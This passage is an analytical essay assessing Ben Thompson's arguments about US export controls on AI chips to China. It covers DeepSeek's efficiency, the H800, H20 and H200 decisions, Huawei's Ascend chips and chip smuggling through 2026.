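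The fourfold rate is Amodei's guess, and he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost. If he is roughly right, American labs were cutting costs just as fast with the best chips, and DeepSeek's overall efficiency needs no special explanation. The controls could still have influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for. Amodei also contradicts Thompson's remark that American labs had spent little time on optimisation. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds ways to get more from its computing power, occasionally by a factor of ten. Thompson could not easily have known this, since these labs publish much less about their methods than DeepSeek does.

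Thompson himself suggested another reason for the low cost. He thought DeepSeek had probably trained V3 partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and wrote that it "would be odd if they didn't". Distillation would have given DeepSeek good training data cheaply, whichever chips it used.

How much scarcity explains also depends on how many chips DeepSeek had, and estimates differ widely. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said it had 50,000 H100s. Thompson suspected that Wang had misread a post by Patel about "Hopper" chips, a family that includes the H800. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay, where he cited a report of 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s combined. Any H100s would have had to be smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with export rules. According to a ChinaTalk summary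 of Chinese industry views, DeepSeek had only 10,000 older A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s bought before the ban, and had not bought any illegal chips.

The May 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues confirms that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s but does not settle how many other chips the company owned. Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips would put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major American labs, and he concluded that the controls were "not the main factor" behind its innovations. Thompson's explanation is easier to believe if DeepSeek had 13,000.

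Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing on ChinaTalk in January 2025, suggested that Thompson might have the cause backwards. Finding efficient methods takes many experiments, which require chips. DeepSeek had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, and the rules also allowed it to rent computing power from Chinese and foreign cloud companies. So its small final training run may have depended on earlier access to a large amount of computing power.

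In remarks quoted by Heim and Huang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He also estimated that the company needed four times as much computing to match the best results, a factor of two for computing and another two for data. Heim and Huang present this as the gap in computing between the United States and China, but as quoted, it describes how much more computing DeepSeek needed for the same result, which is a gap in efficiency. The embargo remark is better evidence that the controls hurt. It is consistent with Thompson's concession that more computing would have helped, but it doesn't show whether the shortage of chips also produced better ideas.

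### Thompson's replies, and the H800 in 2023

Thompson followed the Article with an Update the next day. Andrew Sharp, his podcast co-host, summarised part of it as arguing against calling DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment", because the Soviet Union had not explained how it reached space, whereas DeepSeek had published most of its methods. This weakens the idea that the controls gave China a lasting advantage, because American labs could adopt whatever DeepSeek had learned from its constraints. Heim and Huang similarly argued that a company with a much larger cluster can use the same methods to train a more powerful model, so greater efficiency does not make chips less valuable.

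He and Sharp discussed export controls again later that week on Sharp Tech, in an episode whose notes link to Amodei's essay. In late February, Thompson made the causal claim more cautiously in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, writing that it was "reasonable to argue" that DeepSeek's efficiencies were "downstream from the chip ban". He still thought companies that could buy the best chips had felt less need to look for such efficiencies, though they would "certainly borrow" them.

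The objection most relevant to Thompson's own record is about timing. Heim and Huang wrote that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, because the H800 performed much like an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, had said the same in 2023 and reported that hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's weakened chips had gone to China. Some of that similarity may be due to engineering like DeepSeek's, since Zhao and colleagues call the loss of bandwidth "significant". Either way, V3 is evidence about the 2022 rule, which the government had already replaced. It could not show how Chinese labs would manage once they had to expand or replace their data centres without H800s.

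In 2023 Thompson had treated the H800 as a loophole worth closing, and predicted that its slower links between chips would hinder Chinese AI without stopping it. DeepSeek's V3, trained on H800s, confirmed that they would not stop it. Thompson could have cited V3 as proof that the government should have closed the loophole sooner, but he instead emphasised what DeepSeek had learned from working under the restriction. Neither conclusion necessarily follows. The 2022 rule was a compromise that let China buy very good chips with one deliberate weakness, so DeepSeek's success with them does not show whether the United States would have done better to sell China the H100 or to sell it neither chip.

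## Why did he propose selling advanced chips to China?

By late February 2025 Thompson thought the controls had left the United States more dependent on Taiwan than China was. Chinese companies were learning to manage with SMIC, Huawei's Ascend chips and unusually efficient models. Taiwan's TSMC made almost every chip used in the American AI boom, including those that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design for their own data centres.

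In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a Stratechery Article from 25 February, he proposed ending the chip controls so that Chinese companies, including Huawei, could have chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. Washington could offer this as part of a broader agreement with Beijing. He also wanted to tighten the equipment controls, which he considered mostly a failure. He blamed their generous loopholes on American toolmakers' heavy sales to China. Closing the loopholes, he argued, would cut SMIC and China's other foundries "off at the knees".

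The purpose of both changes was to make it easier for China to buy from TSMC and harder to do without it. Others had reached a similar position, and ICLE mentions combining scepticism about chip controls with support for stronger equipment controls.

The rest of the plan concerned American factories. Thompson wanted subsidies for trailing-edge fabs, because no company would build one to compete with TSMC's old, fully paid-for plants. For leading-edge chips, he wanted the government to arrange for Broadcom or Qualcomm to take over Intel's processor business cheaply in return for guaranteed orders to Intel's fabs, and to subsidise Nvidia chips made there. Thompson expected all this to take years, and he called making Taiwan indispensable to China "the price that needs to be paid in the meantime". *2026.46*, Thompson and Sharp's (2026) weekly overview of their work, described Intel's foundry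 ambitions as still floundering in November 2026.

### Four arguments for selling

Thompson had argued since 2020 that China's need for TSMC discouraged an attack on Taiwan, and he now wanted to restore that need. He expected Huawei to choose TSMC over SMIC if it could, despite what its founder told Xi Jinping about not needing outside manufacturers. TSMC's chips were better, and "the delta is only going to grow". Huawei would still use SMIC, but for fewer chips and with less urgency. Nvidia's chips also come from TSMC, so buying them would increase China's dependence too.

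This argument has two weaknesses. First, chips last for years, so after a war China could keep running the large numbers it had already bought and would lose only future supplies. Second, Beijing would have to trust Washington to keep selling. Thompson himself had written in 2018 that the ZTE order gave China a reason not to rely on imports. With SMIC short of equipment, China would be even more exposed to another cut-off.

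Thompson also argued that the chip controls forced Chinese developers to build an alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek could buy the best Nvidia chips, they would have less reason to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei would struggle to attract developers. But his plan would also give Huawei access to TSMC, which he conceded would make the company "a significant threat to Nvidia's dominance". He was betting that Chinese customers would still prefer Nvidia.

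He also thought DeepSeek's success should make Washington reconsider whether it could cut China off from AI completely. DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that it can't, since the company trained V3 on Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Thompson gave better reasons elsewhere in the article. Running a trained model often depends more on memory bandwidth than on processor speed, and Chinese manufacturers could improve memory bandwidth without a newer process node. China could also make up for inefficient chips by building more data centres and power stations, which it builds faster than the United States does.

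Finally, he feared that successful controls might make war come sooner. He thought China had good reason to wait, because its military and industrial position was improving every year relative to Taiwan's and America's. But waiting would become dangerous for China if the United States developed powerful military AI and China could not. An early attack would be even more tempting if American AI relied on fabs in Taiwan.

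Thompson's DeepSeek argument depends on the controls failing, while his fear of an early attack depends on them succeeding. He can consistently hold both, since together they imply that the controls are either useless or dangerous. But he did not consider that the controls might slow China by a year or two, enough to preserve an American lead without alarming Beijing into war. He also did not estimate how much more dangerous China would be if it bought the best chips and attacked anyway.

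Thompson also acknowledged that selling the chips would "without question, unleash China in terms of AI", which the Biden administration had designed the controls to prevent. He acknowledged too that stricter equipment controls would encourage Chinese rivals to Western toolmakers and leave the Western firms with less money for research. He called some of his proposals distasteful, contrary to his principles and "even downright dangerous". In Stratechery's weekly roundup, Daman Rangoola called the case compelling, but the roundup's summary of Thompson's follow-up Update was more cautious: "Ending the chip ban might be a mistake". Thompson hoped that people who wanted more controls would admit that they too could be wrong.

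### From the H20 ban to the 15% fee

The US government at first tightened its controls instead, barring Nvidia in April 2025 from selling even the weakened H20 chip to China. Thompson concluded that Nvidia would apparently "never be allowed to sell AI accelerators to China again", according to Stratechery's *Trade*, an index of his posts. The government allowed such sales again within months.

The same Update discussed Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a supercomputer that links 384 Ascend chips. In a passage he reprinted in November 2026, Thompson wrote that nobody with a choice would prefer it to Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 chips. Huawei's system took up far more space, used far more power and was more likely to break down. But China had spare electricity and a shortage of advanced chips, so it made sense for Huawei to use power inefficiently to get more computing.

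ECIPE, a European think tank, puts the performance of Huawei's CloudMatrix at double that of Nvidia's system. But the CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips, so each Ascend chip contributes only about 38% as much as each of Nvidia's. Huawei can therefore match an Nvidia system only by making many more chips, which was difficult. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identified the bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024.

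In May 2025 Thompson interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Taiwan. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), Huang said that Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion because of the H20 ban and given up another $15 billion in sales. He valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He also gave a fuller version of the CUDA argument, that more chips in use attract more developers, whose programs make the chips more useful and increase sales. Huang argued that if Nvidia left China, a Chinese platform could grow in the same way and then spread abroad. He had an obvious financial interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is familiar in computing.

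Thompson told him, "For the record, I agree with you." He called it "precisely backwards" to restrict chips while letting China have chipmaking equipment, partly because chips are much harder to track. This was a new, practical argument for his plan. A lithography machine is indeed far harder to hide than a box of processors, but inspectors also need to know what the machine is making, since SMIC had used permitted 28 nm equipment to make 7 nm chips.

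By mid-August the US government was allowing H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. Thompson thought the payment "dubious" but the overall policy "headed in the right direction", according to the summary in Stratechery's *AI Chips*. Bill Bishop, who co-hosts Stratechery's Sharp China podcast, disagreed. In TBPN's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025), he argued that Xi had already ordered Chinese companies to end their dependence on Nvidia, and that they were under pressure to use Ascend chips even if this slowed them down. If Bishop was right, American sales would give China more computing power without changing its plans.

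The equipment half of Thompson's proposal had support among people more favourable to controls. Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025), discussing the H20 reversal, suggested that memory and manufacturing tools might matter more than Nvidia's chips. But China could retaliate against tighter equipment controls, which Thompson had not counted among the drawbacks of his plan in February. In October 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that technology companies need, a move Thompson compared to America's chip controls. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* treats further retaliation of this kind as a risk of stricter equipment controls.

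### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but much faster than the H20. How much faster depends on the measure:

- The Conversation called it "roughly six times more capable", in an article that Pam (2025) reposted as *With Nvidia’s second-best AI chips headed for China, the US shifts priorities*.
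- TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a ratio of 13, from 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200 and 296 trillion for the H20.

The larger ratio appears to count sparsity for the H200 alone. Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles its theoretical speed. Without sparsity, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, 6.7 times as many as the H20. These figures compare arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. The two chips are much closer in memory bandwidth, so the H200's advantage in running finished models is smaller.

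Trump approved the sales after concluding that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) describes the H200 as at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. Both accounts can be true because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by putting more of them into each system, but comparing systems doesn't account for how many Huawei can build.

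Thompson agreed with the decision. In *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips*, Albergotti (2025) quotes his view that it restored a "Sliding Scale" that the United States had used for decades. Under such a policy, the government keeps the newest technology at home and lets exports improve as the frontier advances. The alternative, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place", bars every product above a fixed level, so the gap widens over time. Thompson thought the existing policy had put the United States in a "messy middle" because it was hurting Nvidia and encouraging China to replace American technology without stopping Huawei from building systems that could train large models.

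This policy was more limited than the one he had proposed in February. He had wanted China to have Nvidia's best chips and Huawei to have access to TSMC. White House officials planned to keep approved buyers about 18 months behind, and Huawei remained shut out of TSMC. The passages that Albergotti quotes also rely on Nvidia's competitiveness and China's incentives, and they don't mention deterring an attack on Taiwan.

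Critics thought Washington was giving away its advantage in computing power. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, argued that because China was already strong in engineering and electricity generation, American hardware would be "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie itself thought the effect would depend on how many chips were sold. Selling millions might upend the race, but selling a small number, and using each shipment as leverage, would have a much less dramatic effect.

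Gregory Allen of CSIS challenged the reasoning about Huawei. He told Albergotti that Huawei's chips were "lousy" because of export controls, above all the first Trump administration's decision to cut the company off from TSMC. If Allen was right, Thompson's plan would have removed the main obstacle to Huawei, the competitor he wanted to hold back.

Supply was another problem. TechInsights noted that production was limited, so Chinese orders would compete with those of Nvidia's existing customers. A month later, Thompson (2026) argued in *TSMC Risk* that TSMC's cautious investment was already costing American technology companies billions in lost revenue, and that this was a bigger risk than an invasion of Taiwan. If TSMC's capacity is that scarce, letting China use some of it slows American AI in the short term.

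### Did China want the chips?

Thompson's plan depended on his prediction that China would choose better foreign chips if it could get them. Trump's H200 offer tested part of that prediction. Within a day of the announcement, Chinese regulators were discussing how to permit only "limited access", according to Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025).

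The two governments then set conditions that no buyer could meet. According to AI Central, Washington required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to restrict Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad. The shipments stalled at customs. In April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

Chinese companies did want the chips. One Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* predicted that H200 clusters would help start-ups such as DeepSeek overcome shortages of computing power. Thompson was probably right about what companies preferred, but he had underestimated Beijing's willingness to overrule them. His proposal was only partly tested, since nobody offered China Nvidia's newest chips or gave Huawei access to TSMC. Washington had also banned and then allowed the H20 within a few months,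 which gave Beijing little reason to rely on a new offer.

White House officials told Albergotti that Beijing's reluctance showed China's leaders also believed imports would weaken the drive for domestic alternatives. This supports Thompson's account of how dependence works, but it is a problem for his plan, because Beijing can refuse to buy the chips if it understands that buying them would make it dependent.

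Meanwhile, Chinese chip production grew. According to AI Central, SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and was running pilot production at 5 nm with DUV machines. Thompson had written in February 2025 that SMIC would probably not advance without EUV. The pilot production is some evidence against that prediction, though it does not show that SMIC can make 5 nm chips in volume at a tolerable cost. Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR runs DeepSeek's V4 model.

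Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, much as Thompson does, that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. But he also writes that Beijing wants its own chips and discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's. That makes it hard to know how much of the shift American policy caused, or whether ending the controls would now reverse it.

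### Smuggling and Chinese AI in 2026

While legal sales stalled, Chinese companies obtained restricted chips in other ways. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

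*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in December 2026, presents some of the evidence of smuggling. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap does not prove smuggling by itself, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the trade category includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged roughly $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which the analysts think only AI systems can explain. They put the value visible in public trade data at about $11 billion or more for 2026.

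Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationships with two employees and with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. The board reinstated him 11 days later. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

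The smuggling supports Thompson's claim that chips are hard to track and confirms that Chinese buyers want Nvidia's products. But because TSMC makes those chips, China never became as independent of Taiwan as he had feared, which complicates his deterrence argument. Some Chinese companies also legally rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, until Washington began to restrict this in November 2026.

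Four days after Huang's resignation, Thompson still blamed the conflict partly on Nvidia, writing in *Obituaries* (2026) that the company had done "the bare minimum to abide by the letter of the law". He also thought AI models had become so good at writing software that "any software-based moat will inevitably dry up", including CUDA. This weakens his own case for selling, because if developers can easily move their programs between chips, selling Nvidia chips to China will do less to keep them away from Huawei. Easier switching could also help Huawei even without a ban.

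He still believed China could use electricity to make up for weaker chips. After American voters backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 elections, he wrote in *AI on the Ballot* that China's ability to build might become "an insurmountable advantage" once it mastered leading-edge chips. This makes his case for tighter equipment controls more urgent, since the controls are meant to delay China's mastery of those chips.

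Chinese models were close to American ones by the summer of 2026. In July, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was approaching the state of the art. At the end of November, however, the research firm Gavekal (2026) wrote that Chinese developers were falling farther behind and that American restrictions on remote computing were adding to their difficulties.

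In the same Stratechery article, Thompson argued that distillation gave Chinese labs a big advantage. Chip controls do not prevent distillation, so even perfect enforcement could not have cut China off from AI. The controls can still limit how many customers a Chinese company serves. That July, for example, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because demand was too high.
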